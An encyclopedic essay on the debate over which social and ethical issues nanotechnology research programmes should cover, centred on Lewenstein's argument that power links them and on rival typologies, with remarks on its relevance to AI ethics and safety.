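# Which issues count as social and ethical issues in emerging technologies: the debate in nanotechnology and its relevance to AI ethics

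## Nanotechnology and the research programmes on its social effects

Social and ethical issues (SEI) in a new technology are questions about how the technology and society shape each other, and about who gains, who loses and who decides. Since about 1990, governments have funded research on such questions alongside the science itself, first in genetics and later in nanotechnology. Someone has to define what this research covers, and a problem left out has a weaker claim to funding. Scholars of nanotechnology openly debated what to include, mostly between 2003 and the early 2010s. Much the same debate has since arisen over artificial intelligence (AI).

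### What nanotechnology is

Nanotechnology is the measuring and making of things at the scale of atoms and molecules, usually between 1 and 100 nanometres. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 100,000 nanometres wide, according to the Wilson Center. Engineers want to work at this size because materials behave differently there. Graphite, carbon nanotubes (hollow cylinders) and "buckyballs" (cage-shaped molecules) are all pure carbon, but they have very different properties. Yet Baird and Vogt pointed out in *Societal and Ethical Interactions with Nanotechnology ("SEIN")* that the safety data sheets for the nanotubes and buckyballs were identical to the one for graphite.

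The early products were modest. At a 2003 hearing, published as the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), a congressman mentioned stain-resistant trousers and sunscreens that block ultraviolet light. Some products were also old. Mody (2008), in *The larger world of nano*, gives the example of carbon black, a nanoparticle that colours industrial crayons and is used in tyre rubber. Binney & Smith made it before introducing Crayola crayons in 1903. The word "nanotechnology" covered all these products and much more. Schummer, in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, complained that researchers in almost every scientific discipline were relabelling their newest work "nano" though they had little in common.

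Hopes for nanotechnology went far beyond its existing products. Industry experts at a National Nanotechnology Initiative workshop in December 2003 thought nanotechnology could be in nearly half of all new products within ten years, from cancer treatments to water filters for whole cities. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told the House committee that it would help overcome pollution, poverty, disease and even ageing.

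In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) introduced a wider public to the idea of tiny self-replicating robots that escape control. In the extreme version, known as "grey goo", a swarm of them consumes everything. Other worries were more immediate. Nanoparticles might be small enough to enter living tissue and poison it, sensors too small to see might end privacy in public places, and new materials might put the workers who made the old ones out of a job. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, wanted a moratorium on synthetic nanoparticles.

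### The genome project's set-aside

The model for funding research on such worries came from genetics. In October 1988 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, became the first head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and announced that part of the project's budget would go to studying its effects on society. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," he said, as quoted in the National Academies' *Society's Choices* (1995). He added that people were afraid of genetic knowledge when they should see it as an opportunity. The programme therefore arguably had two aims from the start, finding out what might go wrong and reassuring people, which do not always call for the same research.

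The research took the name ethical, legal and social implications, or ELSI. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) describes how its funding grew. The genome centre at NIH began by giving 3 percent of its budget to ELSI grants and reached 5 percent in 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, gave a steady 3 percent after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials in a hearing for setting nothing aside. In 1993 Congress passed a law requiring the NIH share to be "not less than 5 percent". The rule still applies to the centre's successor, the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) puts the set-aside for fiscal 2023 at $23.53 million.

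A funder that sets aside money for research on social effects has to list the topics it will support. The NIH's 1990 call for proposals listed nine, including fairness in insurance and employment, privacy, reproductive decisions, commercialisation, the past misuse of genetics in eugenics, and philosophical questions about what health and disease are. European funders adopted the idea from 1994 under the name ELSA, which replaced the "implications" in ELSI with "aspects", and extended it to nanotechnology in the 2000s.

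The arrangement also gave the body that ran the science control of the money for questioning it. In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed an anthology on behavioural genetics that the programme's working group had planned. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits. The sociologist Troy Duster, who took over from Andrews for a time, wanted the group to be independent of the genome centre. He also said it was absurd how the money was divided between mapping genes and studying the consequences, and suggested an equal split.

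### From genetically modified food to the nanotechnology budget

On 21 January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a joint programme of six federal agencies. The White House's *President Clinton's Budget Makes Investments in National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) puts the first-year request at $497 million, 84 percent more than the agencies had been spending on nanotechnology. Of that, $28 million, or a little under 6 percent, was for "Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications and Workforce". The share looks similar to the genome project's, but it also had to pay for worker training. Schummer also found the pairing puzzling in the announcement, which presents the study of ethical and legal implications, alongside job training, as a means to a skilled workforce and rapid progress.

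According to Mody, the planners wanted ELSI research in the programme even before it began, for two reasons. They believed that the genome project's ELSI research had headed off public suspicion, for instance that the project was a cover for eugenics. They also expected nanotechnology to change life so thoroughly that society would need help to prepare.

The first reason reflected a more recent memory, the public rejection of genetically modified (GM) food, above all in Europe. At the 2003 House hearing Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat on the committee, cited GM food and nuclear power as technologies that bad public perceptions had hurt. He said that researchers could not once again simply tell people to trust them. His Republican colleague Nick Smith hoped that research on societal concerns would weaken the campaigns of groups that he accused of scaremongering. A few weeks later the philosopher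 Davis Baird, who led a team at the University of South Carolina studying nanotechnology's effects on society, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that nanotechnology could avoid the fate of genetically modified organisms if research on its ethical side could "co-evolve" with the technology.

All three wanted the research, but for different purposes. Smith saw it largely as a way to maintain public support. Baird wanted ethicists in the laboratory early enough to affect the work.

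The planners probably also misread the GM case. Many of them took it to show that people fear poisons, and concluded that toxicology and public education would be enough to prevent similar opposition to nanotechnology. Mody, drawing on historical and sociological studies of the controversy, thinks the opposition to GM food grew out of unease about globalisation and unaccountable companies, and out of a distrust of institutions left over from episodes such as the mad cow disease scare of 1996. On his account, worries about toxicity mattered mainly because the benefits of GM crops seemed to go to large corporations while any risks fell on consumers and the environment. If he is right, a programme that learned from GM food should have made corporate accountability and the sharing of risk top priorities. The planners may also have overestimated the risk of a backlash. Mody cites surveys in which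 large majorities in Europe and North America viewed nanotechnology positively or neutrally, and one in which people who knew *Prey* had a better opinion of nanotechnology than people who did not.

The promised research was slow to appear. The House committee's briefing for the hearing quotes a 2002 National Academy of Sciences review of how the National Science Foundation (NSF), the largest funder in the NNI, handled the initiative's first year. NSF had invited proposals on societal implications, but it received few and funded none. The Academy's reviewers put much of the blame on the design of the competition. Societal studies were one of six optional extras in a call aimed at physical scientists and engineers, and the committees that judged the proposals included no social scientists. NSF's directorate for the social sciences had received none of the nanotechnology money. By 2003 NSF was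 requiring applicants for one kind of nanotechnology centre to include a societal component.

### The 2003 Act

President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (U.S. Congress, 2003) on 3 December 2003. It gave the programme a legal basis and authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years.

Section 2(b)(10) requires the programme to ensure that people consider "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" while the technology is still in development. It gives two examples, the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and its use to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity". Four duties follow:

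- set up a research programme to identify the concerns and spread the results;
- make the new interdisciplinary nanotechnology centres work on them;
- integrate this work with the laboratory research "insofar as possible";
- hold regular public discussions, such as citizens' panels and consensus conferences.

Section 9 adds a national "preparedness center" to study nanotechnology's implications and recommend how to prevent or deal with problems. The funding section divides the money by agency and, unlike the 1993 genome law, reserves no percentage for any of this work.

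Section 5(c) requires the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, to study what responsible development of nanotechnology would need. The study must cover at least six topics: self-replicating nanoscale machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. Section 5(b) requires a companion study of whether molecular self-assembly is a technically feasible way to manufacture materials and devices.

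The six topics are an odd selection given the worries that members of Congress had voiced that spring. The list omits toxic nanoparticles, although the committee's own briefing had called their possible effect on health and the environment one of the more salient concerns. It also omits lost jobs, and it covers privacy only in relation to encryption. Two of the six topics concern self-replicating machines. Mody's explanation is that Congress meant the societal provisions largely to help scientists answer Joy and Crichton, and the wording of section 5(c) fits that well. The National Research Council had to address these six topics but could add others at its own discretion, since the Act introduces the list with "including, but not limited to".

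The general wording also varies. The concerns are "ethical, legal, environmental" in one clause and "societal, ethical, and environmental" a few lines later. The section on the advisory panel adds the workforce, and the section on the preparedness centre adds education. Congress never defined "appropriate", so the officials who run the programme decide which societal concerns qualify. The subsection that calls for attention to ethics also calls for "accelerating the deployment" of nanotechnology in the private sector. In *Integrating societal concerns into nanotechnology R&D*, Fisher and Mahajan identify a tension among the activities that the Act requires and trace it to divergent motives behind American policy.

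### "Implications", "issues" and "interactions"

The NSF called the subject of this research "societal and ethical implications". In *What Counts as a 'Social and Ethical Issue' in Nanotechnology?*, Bruce Lewenstein (2005), a scholar of science communication at Cornell University, argued that "implications" suggests science and technology come first and the consequences follow, an order that the history of science does not support. He preferred "issues". For example, American law has encouraged universities since 1980 to patent what they discover with public money, and Lewenstein cites research suggesting that this pulled some academics towards projects with commercial potential. Society influenced the research in this case before any product existed, so looking only at the effects of finished products would miss that influence.

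Ronald Sandler, a philosopher at Northeastern University, reached the same preference for a different reason. Sandler (2009) wrote in *Nanotechnology* that the implications of nanotechnology are not yet settled, and that people hope to influence them by dealing with the issues now. On this view, people can work on a technology's issues before its implications can be known. One such issue is unequal access to health care, which would affect a new medical device as soon as it was introduced.

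Baird and Vogt chose the word "interactions". They complained that most earlier work had "black-boxed" the science, studying its impacts without looking at what happened inside the laboratory. They wanted scientists, engineers and everyone else with a stake to discuss values and technical prospects together, in something like a huge town meeting. They do not quite keep to this, because they also write that part of the purpose of the research is to help "promote a smooth technological transition", which assumes that the transition should happen.

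The label alone probably has less effect on which issues get studied than these authors imply. The genome programme used the word "implications" and still funded work on eugenics and commercial ownership. The 2003 Act uses "concerns", "implications" and "issues" more or less interchangeably. Budgets separate the issues more clearly. The NNI usually budgets for research on toxicity, exposure at work and pollution, called environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, separately from ELSI. For 2009, Mody reports, it planned $76.4 million for EHS and $40.7 million for education, public outreach and all research on societal questions combined.

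Work on AI is divided in a comparable way. *AI ethics* usually means research and policy on fairness, privacy, accountability, labour and similar effects of AI on people and society. *AI safety* means research and policy on preventing severe harm from AI, whether through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Congress included superhuman AI under "societal concerns" in a nanotechnology law, but today the topic would fall mostly under AI safety.

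Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House hearing, asked his witnesses to keep social consequences, ethical questions, deliberate misuse and environmental harm separate. Lewenstein distrusted such divisions because he thought questions of fairness, equity, justice and above all power ran through all the categories. Each man had a rule in mind for sorting problems. So did whoever chose the six topics in section 5(c), but the Act does not give the test a problem had to meet to be included.

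## Lewenstein's argument that power is what the issues share

Lewenstein looked for such a test by starting with problems that people already called social and ethical and asking what they had in common. His paper appeared in *HYLE*, a journal of the philosophy of chemistry, but it also had a practical use. He wrote an earlier draft for the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure Network, a group of laboratories that NSF funded so that outside researchers could use their equipment. Cornell led the network and had promised NSF that it would work on social and ethical issues, and Lewenstein was on the team that needed to define what that work would cover.

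### From separate headings to a common principle

American officials, as Lewenstein read their documents, had sorted nanotechnology's effects on society into four groups:

- economic and political effects, such as the decline of companies whose products nanotechnology displaces;
- science and education, chiefly the training of students for a field that crosses disciplines;
- medicine, the environment, space exploration and national security;
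- "social, ethical, legal, and cultural" effects, such as privacy, research ethics, conflicts of interest and a "nano-divide" between people who have the technology and people who do not.

Lewenstein found it odd that the last group was treated separately, since losing a job to a new material is as much a social matter as losing one's privacy. A 2004 British report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had made a similar division, giving regulatory, environmental and "social and ethical" issues a chapter each.

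This complaint about the official documents is only partly fair. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's report on its December 2003 workshop has ten themes, and it does separate "Ethics, Governance, Risk, and Uncertainty" from national security, education and the economy. But all ten come under the title "Societal Implications", and the first is "Productivity and Equity". The participants wanted research on how social and economic forces spread benefits and risks across classes and countries, which is close to what Lewenstein wanted. According to *NSF and the Societal Dimensions of Nano-science and Technology*, one of the three headings at an earlier NSF workshop, in September 2000, was "Ethical Issues and Public Involvement in Decision Making", which grouped ethics with the question of who decides. Officials did divide the subject up, but people could still raise fairness under an economic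 heading. The 2003 organisers drew a firmer line around technical research on health and the environment, which they left to other workshops.

Lewenstein suspected that the confusion came from defining the category before looking at the issues. He borrowed a metaphor from engineers, who can make a tiny structure "top-down", by etching material away, or "bottom-up", by assembling it from atoms and molecules. Working from the bottom up, he gathered issues from the reports and discussions of the previous few years, without sorting them into ethical and non-ethical, and looked for a connection. He did not think the list was complete, but he believed it covered the main issues that others had identified.

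| Group | An example he gives | Questions he raises |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Nanoparticles that people may inhale, and toxic waste from factories | Do investors, workers or neighbours bear the risk? Who gains from cleaner materials, and who decides? |
| Workforce | Training in a country where local authorities control the schools and their funding varies widely | Will some students get easier access to new techniques? How far do money and local politics settle it? |
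| Privacy | A person who films shoppers, identifies them with face-recognition software and sends them advertising | Who controls access to information? |
| National and international politics | The American drive for technological leadership, and states that build "nano centers" to attract business | What does a country owe its allies, poorer countries and its own regions? |
| Intellectual property | Universities that patent publicly funded discoveries | How can public and private interests be balanced? |
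| Human enhancement | Implants that treat an illness but could also improve healthy people | Should the patient and surgeon decide, or the scientists, or society at large? |

Most of these questions are about who benefits, who bears the risk or who decides. Lewenstein concluded that all the issues involve "fairness, equity, justice, and especially power in social relationships", and said this is what makes them ethical issues. He saw an underlying argument in debates about how nanotechnology should develop, about who should control such decisions in a society where some groups have much more power than others.

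He then applied the principle to topics that look less like ethics: media coverage, public opinion, rhetoric, and the history and philosophy of nanotechnology. Many researchers complained that the press focused on risks. Lewenstein noted that there was little evidence for this, and that coverage of science and even of biotechnology had been overwhelmingly positive. He still counted the complaint as an issue of power, because the researchers wanted to define the proper development of their field without interference from, say, a politically skilled coalition of opponents. He granted that a scholar can study how a slogan about revolutionary change raises investors' expectations without directly dealing with ethics, but he included rhetoric anyway because any line drawn within it would be arbitrary. He included history and philosophy partly because historians and philosophers often bring questions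 of fairness and power to light.

By this point, the reason for including items on the list has changed. Worker exposure is on the list because workers might be treated unfairly, whereas history is on it because historians might notice ethical issues. History is therefore a way of finding ethical issues rather than an ethical issue itself.

Finally, Lewenstein held that anyone who fixes in advance what counts as social or ethical is exercising power, "whether deliberate or not", because the definition affects what others can legitimately study. In *Nanotech Challenges, Part II*, their editorial for the journal issue, Baird and Schummer (2005) took him to conclude that separating social and ethical issues from other issues is already an act of political power. *Shaping the Ethics of an Emergent Field* offers some support, since it finds that scientists and policymakers play a major role in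 establishing what society regards as nanotechnology's benefits and risks.

Lewenstein worried about scientists' power in new fields, where the scientists themselves are unsure what is possible. They need other people's views at that stage, but their standing lets them act without asking for any. He did not accuse them of holding their power illegitimately.

### Setting a safety limit for nanomaterial workers

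Lewenstein illustrates the argument in a few sentences about safety standards for people who manufacture nanomaterials.

Suppose a factory makes carbon nanotubes and some escape into the air as dust. Toxicologists try to estimate how much lung disease a given concentration would cause over a working life. To use invented figures, one limit would leave one worker in a thousand ill, and a stricter limit, which requires expensive ventilation, would leave one in ten thousand ill. Toxicology cannot determine which limit to adopt, because someone has to weigh the workers' health against the cost, and the people with a stake in the answer are in very different positions. The manufacturer saves money under the looser limit, probably holds the exposure records and may be able to threaten to move production elsewhere. The workers breathe the dust, and unless they have a union to bargain through, they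 may have little choice but to accept it or leave.

Real negotiators in 2005 would not have had good figures. Lewenstein cites the chemist Vicki Colvin on how little data there was about the environmental effects of nanomaterials. The two sides would also have had to agree on what to do until better data arrived, and delay might have suited one side more than the other.

How a funder classifies this case affects what people learn about it. A safety programme would pay for studies of dose, exposure and filters. A programme on national competitiveness might compare the cost of the limit with costs abroad. Both kinds of study are worth having, but neither programme is likely to fund research into whether the workers saw the exposure records, or who sat on the committee that chose the limit. Lewenstein argues that if "social and ethical issues" excludes safety, work and economics, nobody is responsible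 for asking such questions. A weaker version of the claim, that the questions might be asked but only by luck, would still matter.

A small example comes from his own project. Viseu spent three years as the in-house social scientist at the Cornell NanoScale Facility, the laboratory that led the network, and described the experience in a 2015 article. At one staff meeting, her colleagues were planning training videos for the laboratory's machines, to prevent accidents and make people follow the safety rules. She suggested asking the outside users which machines gave them trouble. After a silence, someone said that there were "so many problems with that". The manager offered to talk to users who were "accommodating". Viseu points out that this missed the users who were having difficulty with the equipment and so might cause an accident.

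The staff chose whom to consult, and that choice could have affected how safe the laboratory was. Nobody at the meeting would have called their discussion of procedures and tools a discussion of power. This is one participant's account, and the staff may have had better reasons than she reports. Careless users put the staff in danger too. Still, her account fits Lewenstein's claim that a safety decision can involve power without anyone saying so.

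### Does power make an issue ethical?

Lewenstein began with other people's lists, so he was likely to miss whatever they had missed. He also left out some things that were on them. He objected to officials separating national security from social and ethical issues, but none of his six groups covers weapons or other military uses. The 2003 Act, which he cites, names self-replicating machines and AI that exceeds human capacity. His survey never mentions such AI, and it mentions the machines only as frightening images that worry promoters of nanotechnology. Perhaps he thought both too far-fetched. If so, he ruled out some issues as implausible before applying his test of power, and he does not say so.

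He also set aside the dispute over what nanotechnology is, so his bottom-up survey still depended on a boundary that somebody else had drawn. A review of the book that reprints his paper, *Nanotechnology Challenges* (2009), argues that this dispute cannot be separated from the technology's implications, because people describe those implications in ways that favour their own version of the science. Dust in long-established factories belongs on the list of issues if carbon black in tyre rubber counts as nanotechnology, but the list might start with runaway replication if the word means molecular machines.

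A more basic problem is that a feature all the issues share need not be what makes them ethical issues. All six groups also involve money and scientific uncertainty, and nobody would say that uncertainty makes them ethical issues. Sandler's classification of nanotechnology's issues, as the Pew Charitable Trusts summarise it, treats power relations as one of several aspects that cut across every type of issue, including how people evaluate risks and whether society can respond. Lewenstein's survey does not show why power should be the defining one.

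One way to test Lewenstein's argument is to remove the inequality of power from a case and see whether an ethical question remains. If the nanotube workers owned the factory, shared the profits and the exposure equally, and voted on the safety limit, most of what was troubling about the original case would disappear, which suggests that Lewenstein had identified something important. But if they voted unanimously to wash the dust into a lake where it would kill fish that nobody eats, many people would still think there was a moral question about the fish, even though no person had been overruled or made to carry a risk for someone else's benefit.

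Lewenstein's paper mentions animals once, in the introduction, as creatures that might inhale nanoparticles. In the same issue of the journal, the editors, Baird and Schummer, placed it next to a paper by Christopher Preston, who starts from the intrinsic value of evolution and ecologies, meaning that they matter apart from their usefulness to people. The editors called the two approaches complementary and advised reading them together, but the conclusions differ. On a view like Preston's, releasing an uncontrollable replicator could be wrong even if everybody had agreed to it and shared the benefits equally. Lewenstein wrote about "power in social relationships", and the groups he names, such as corporations, labour and the elderly, are all groups of people. One could extend "power" to include human power over animals and ecosystems, but it is hard to see what the term would then exclude.

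The word "power" is imprecise even when it applies only to people. Political theorists distinguish power over others from the power to do something. Privacy can involve a company's power over its customers or a customer's power to control personal information, and Lewenstein does not say which he means. Power is also not good or bad in itself, as he accepts when he discusses scientists. In his formula, fairness, equity and justice are the moral standards, and power is one of the things they apply to. The phrase "especially power" therefore seems to emphasize the wrong term, at least in an explanation of why an issue is ethical.

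The question "who decides?" is also too broad to pick out social and ethical issues, because it arises for any decision a group has to make, including the choice of a standard plug. In the case of human enhancement, it draws attention away from the moral problem. Lewenstein mentions the boundary between treating people and changing them, and the dispute over what counts as "human" and "natural", but he soon moves on to how society might reach a consensus and who should determine which research goes ahead. Even in a perfectly fair assembly, members voting on memory implants would need reasons to vote one way or the other. Some reasons would concern power, such as whether only the rich could afford the implants, but others would not, such as whether there is anything wrong with altering a healthy mind.

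Finally, a funder cannot decide what to pay for by using a label that fits nearly everything. Lewenstein himself wrote that any advance in nanotechnology "necessarily has societal implications". Such a wide category can also help an agency avoid awkward questions. Workforce training is a social and ethical issue by Lewenstein's test, so an agency could have spent its whole share of the NNI's first "ELSI and workforce" money on courses for technicians and claimed to have dealt with ethics.

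By May 2009 the National Nanotechnology Initiative was using something like the wide category. Its web page *Ethical, Legal, and Other Societal Issues* listed economic, ethical, legal and cultural implications together with education, quality of life and national security, combining much of what Lewenstein had seen kept apart. But toxicology still had a separate budget, and merging the other headings did not guarantee that anyone would study power.

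### What survives if the principle is not a definition

Lewenstein can reply that he only wanted to remove a boundary between two groups of issues, whereas much of this criticism assumes he was offering a definition that fits all ethical issues and nothing else. To show that the boundary is arbitrary, he only needs to find the same kind of question on both sides of it. If an unfair spread of burdens and benefits is a reason to call the "nano-divide" an ethical issue, it is a reason to call worker safety one too. This argument requires only that unfairness be enough to make an issue ethical, so other things can make an issue ethical as well. Preston's concern for ecosystems is therefore not a counterexample, and Lewenstein could add it to the list, along with weapons.

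Much of the paper supports this reading. Lewenstein says that his principles could provide a frame for "a broader definition", which implies that the definition is still to come, and he ends by asking that issues be allowed to emerge "wherever they appear". But he also claims more than this elsewhere. He sets out to build "a principle for identifying" the issues, and he says outright that they are ethical because of the questions they share. The reply therefore defends a more modest version of the paper than the one he wrote, though that version is probably better.

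Even the modest version of Lewenstein's argument has to show that a particular boundary stops people from seeing something that matters. He cannot object to a boundary merely because drawing it is an exercise of power, since using his own principle to choose research projects would also draw one, and he accepts that power can be legitimate. He has a good case for the factory workers, because the boundary could hide their weak position in the negotiations. His case is much weaker for rhetoric or the history of science, since it is not clear who would be worse off if a university classified them under another name.

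The reply also does not solve the problem of priorities, because someone with a fixed budget still has to choose what to fund. Lewenstein's questions could help, for example if money went first to cases where the people who face the gravest risks have the least say. The nanotube workers would then come before a study of slogans. Lewenstein does not take this step, and it would require a way to judge how grave a harm is, which his principle does not provide.

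The tension between an open-ended category and a usable list soon arose in practice. Viseu and Lewenstein sent his paper, with one other reading, to the 81 undergraduates in the network's research programme. The facility's director told Viseu that he disliked the text and expected the students to dislike it too. He compared it to old mathematics classes that taught the language of mathematics instead of two plus two is four. At her job interview, he had already asked her to name nanotechnology's social and ethical implications. She came to believe that he wanted a short list of risks for scientists to tick off so that they could go into the laboratory and stop worrying. She wrote an introduction for the website explaining that no one could list the issues in advance, and it stayed online for years. But management insisted that she build a database of publications on the subject, which then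 appeared in the yearly reports to NSF.

The director had a point, because a student with one summer in a laboratory needs examples, and "look for power" gives little guidance. But people given a list may also feel free to stop looking for other issues. In *Integrating and Enacting 'Social and Ethical Issues' in Nanotechnology Practices* (2012), Viseu and Maguire drew on interviews with scientists, engineers and policymakers who had attended a symposium at the facility. They found that people treated the issues as obligations and problems to solve, as something one does not do in the laboratory, or as part of scientific practice. Lewenstein had argued for the last of these, and the tick-box approach that Viseu feared fits the first.

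Some later readers have remembered the paper mainly for its list. In *From Nano to Quantum*, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) draw lessons from nanotechnology for the ethics of quantum technologies. They cite Lewenstein as an example of the early "inventories of ethical issues", and say that the debate shrank to "rote checklists of basic concerns". This criticism fits poorly with his argument that nobody should fix the category in advance, but it is understandable, because the middle of his paper is an inventory whose six headings can be copied without the argument. Shelley-Egan and De Jong want the ethics of quantum technology to address "issues of politics and power", which is more or less what Lewenstein had asked for twenty years earlier.

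### "Information science" and the ethics of AI

Lewenstein closed by claiming that virtually every argument in the paper would hold if one replaced "nanotechnology" with "biotechnology", "information science" or "cognitive science". This seems right about the form of the argument, since none of its steps depends on size. His privacy example, in which someone identifies shoppers by their faces and looks them up in public databases, needs nanotechnology only to make computers cheaper, and it would fit easily into a discussion of AI today. The argument's weaknesses also carry over, since a survey of AI's ethical issues that started from existing lists would tend to repeat their omissions.

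Some writers on AI now make power central. Mühlhoff (2025), in *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, wants AI ethics to expose power structures, demand democratic regulation, and move beyond debates about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Lewenstein used power to include more issues, but Mühlhoff's version could exclude alignment or give it lower priority, even though a failure of alignment might well harm people who had no say in building the system.

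In *Politicizing Data*, Asaro (2023) doubts that ethics is the right tool for examining power. He argues that an ethics centred on individual responsibility is a poor basis for social policy, and that a critique of AI needs theories of social values and of how power works across whole systems. By contrast, an article from Santa Clara University argues that anyone who reasons about rights and justice already has to deal with imbalances of power. The disagreement is partly about how narrowly to use the word "ethics". Lewenstein used it broadly, paired it with "social" and called questions of benefit and obligation "fundamentally political", so Asaro's criticism applies more to narrower kinds of ethics than to Lewenstein's.

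A broad label can also put the researchers it covers at a disadvantage. Waelen (2026), in *Existentialists wanted*, observes that the wider research community seems to treat philosophical work on AI as relevant only when it helps to address AI's ethical and societal implications. Lewenstein similarly counted the history and philosophy of nanotechnology among the social and ethical issues because of what they reveal about fairness and power. A historian who simply wants to know how the field came about should not have to promise insight into fairness and power as well.

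## Other tests for what makes an issue an ethical one

Other scholars of nanotechnology proposed tests that do not depend on power. Some sorted issues by where they come from, some by whether engineers already accept the values at stake, and one group developed a procedure for finding issues that nobody had listed. Two cases help to compare these tests: the nanotube factory, where workers breathe in the dust, and the question of whether an AI system could have moral status, meaning that people could wrong the system itself, as they can wrong a person or a dog. Nobody doubts that the workers matter morally, and the uncertainty is about how much the nanotubes will harm them, whereas in the AI case it is uncertain whether there is anyone to harm.

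### Where an issue comes from

Sandler starts from a goal. A technology should contribute to human flourishing in socially just and environmentally sustainable ways, and a problem is a social and ethical issue for nanotechnology if it affects how far nanotechnology does so. He then sorts the issues into five types, which can overlap:

- *Social context issues* come from faults that society already has, such as unequal access to health care. Nanotechnology does not cause the fault but may make it worse.
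- *Contested moral issues* come from practices that a substantial number of citizens want to prohibit, such as the development of biological weapons or research on embryonic stem cells.
- *Technoculture issues* come from the role that society gives to technology, such as the habit of treating symptoms with a "techno-fix" and leaving the causes alone.
- *Form of life issues* arise when technology changes the facts on which social norms rest. If medicine added five or ten healthy years to the average life, people might marry at different ages, and public pensions would need adjusting.
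- *Transformational issues* would force people to rethink basic moral ideas. One of his examples is the creation of self-aware, autonomous AI systems, which he calls "artifactual persons".

His main example of the first type is where companies will build nanotechnology factories. In 2000, people of colour made up 56 percent of the population within three kilometres of America's commercial hazardous waste facilities, and 30 percent elsewhere. New factories would probably also be built disproportionately near people of colour. Nobody could discover this by studying nanotubes, because the causes are zoning, lending and political influence.

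The techno-fix example is about asthma, which affects about a quarter of the children in Harlem and Washington Heights. Three-quarters of Manhattan's bus depots are in these neighbourhoods. Sandler imagines a federal project that uses nanotechnology to find the genes that make local children susceptible, and activists who object that cleaner buses or moving the depots would work sooner and cost less. A safety review could find the genetic tools safe without addressing this objection.

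The typology leaves out both legal issues and "workplace and professional ethics". His examples of the latter are laboratory conduct and publishing, so he probably did not mean to exclude issues affecting factory workers. He also rejects the idea that the purpose of studying these issues is to win public acceptance. On his account, a problem does not qualify merely because it might hurt sales.

The rule for contested moral issues is odd because it depends on how many people object. If citizens stopped objecting to biological weapons, the weapons would no longer meet the definition, but they would be just as wrong. But Sandler also says that the objections may have merit and that people can examine them by argument, so the number of objectors seems to indicate to officials where a dispute exists, not who is right.

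A bigger difficulty is the number of social context issues, which he calls "legion". They range from unfair tariffs to the shortage of women in engineering. He anticipates the objection that a nanotechnology programme cannot fix all of society, and replies that it is a fallacy to give up because perfection is impossible. That is a good argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't show which issues to address first.

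Robert McGinn of Stanford University applied the point about context more widely. He argued that ethical issues related to nanotechnology come from combinations of technical and social factors, not from the technology alone. He wanted people to drop the word "nanoethics" and speak of ethical issues related to nanotechnology in society, because the shorter term might encourage the belief that technology develops by itself and society has to adapt. In the factory, the technical factor is a fibre that may stay in the body for a long time, and the main social factor is the workers' weak bargaining position.

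McGinn's account is a good guide to where to look for ethical issues, but it excludes very little. A dispute between two companies over the price of nanotubes, for example, also combines technical and social factors. The account explains how an issue arises, but not why it is an ethical one.

### Values that engineers already accept

Godman (2008), in *But Is It Unique to Nanotechnology?*, proposed two cross-cutting distinctions. They help to sort issues more than to decide which ones count as ethical, since she was willing to include a social consequence in nanoethics whenever people were discussing whether it was good or bad.

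Godman first distinguished *ensuing* issues, which may follow once people apply the technology, from *procedural* issues, which concern how people manage it and make decisions about it. Her example was the "nano-divide" between rich and poor, which most writers had treated as a future risk. She argued that it is mainly a procedural issue, because wealthy countries already choose which research to fund, and those choices will affect who benefits. She drew on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that social institutions should distribute basic liberties fairly rather than maximise some good such as welfare. If he is right, decisions must be fair now, not only once the divide appears. She proposed opening research and regulation to a wider range of people.

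The other distinction is between values that are *internal* to the development of a technology and values that are *external* to it. In nanotechnology, health, safety and environmental sustainability are usually internal, because engineers either aim at them or need to respect them to get a product onto the market. Privacy and justice are usually external, because people apply them to the technology from outside. The classification depends on the application. For a device that encrypts messages, privacy would be internal and sustainability perhaps external.

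Godman observed that internal values have an advantage over external ones, though she did not think they mattered more. Nobody has to argue that health is worth protecting, whereas an external value becomes controversial as soon as it gets in the way. She therefore wanted ethical discussion to focus on conflicts between the two. For example, a sensor that monitors a patient's health may also invade the patient's privacy, and health will tend to take priority unless someone argues for privacy.

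The Dutch scholars Tsjalling Swierstra and Hedwig te Molder described a similar bias with the terms "hard" and "soft" impacts. A hard impact is measurable, plainly harmful and clearly caused by the technology, such as poisoning by a chemical. Soft impacts are changes in habits, relationships and norms. It is often unclear whether these changes are bad, and users help to bring them about. Swierstra and te Molder criticised institutions for neglecting soft impacts, and did not recommend using the distinction to decide which issues count as ethical.

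Sandler illustrates the difficulty with a scenario in which people move more and more of their friendships, worship and politics into virtual worlds. They spend less time with clubs, volunteer groups and their families, but their virtual relationships come to mean more to them. No regulator could set a safe daily limit for virtual friendship. There is nobody obvious to sue, since the users chose to log on. A government that tried to discourage the shift would have to take a position on how people should spend their free time, which liberal democracies generally try to avoid. Officials face none of these problems with hard impacts, so institutions have reasons to prefer dealing with them that are unrelated to how much is at stake.

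American policy showed this preference. In 2005 the President's science advisers wrote that the National Nanotechnology Initiative should look at implications "beyond just the environmental and health effects". As Sandler complained, they did not say what these other implications were, who should discuss them or what the discussion should achieve.

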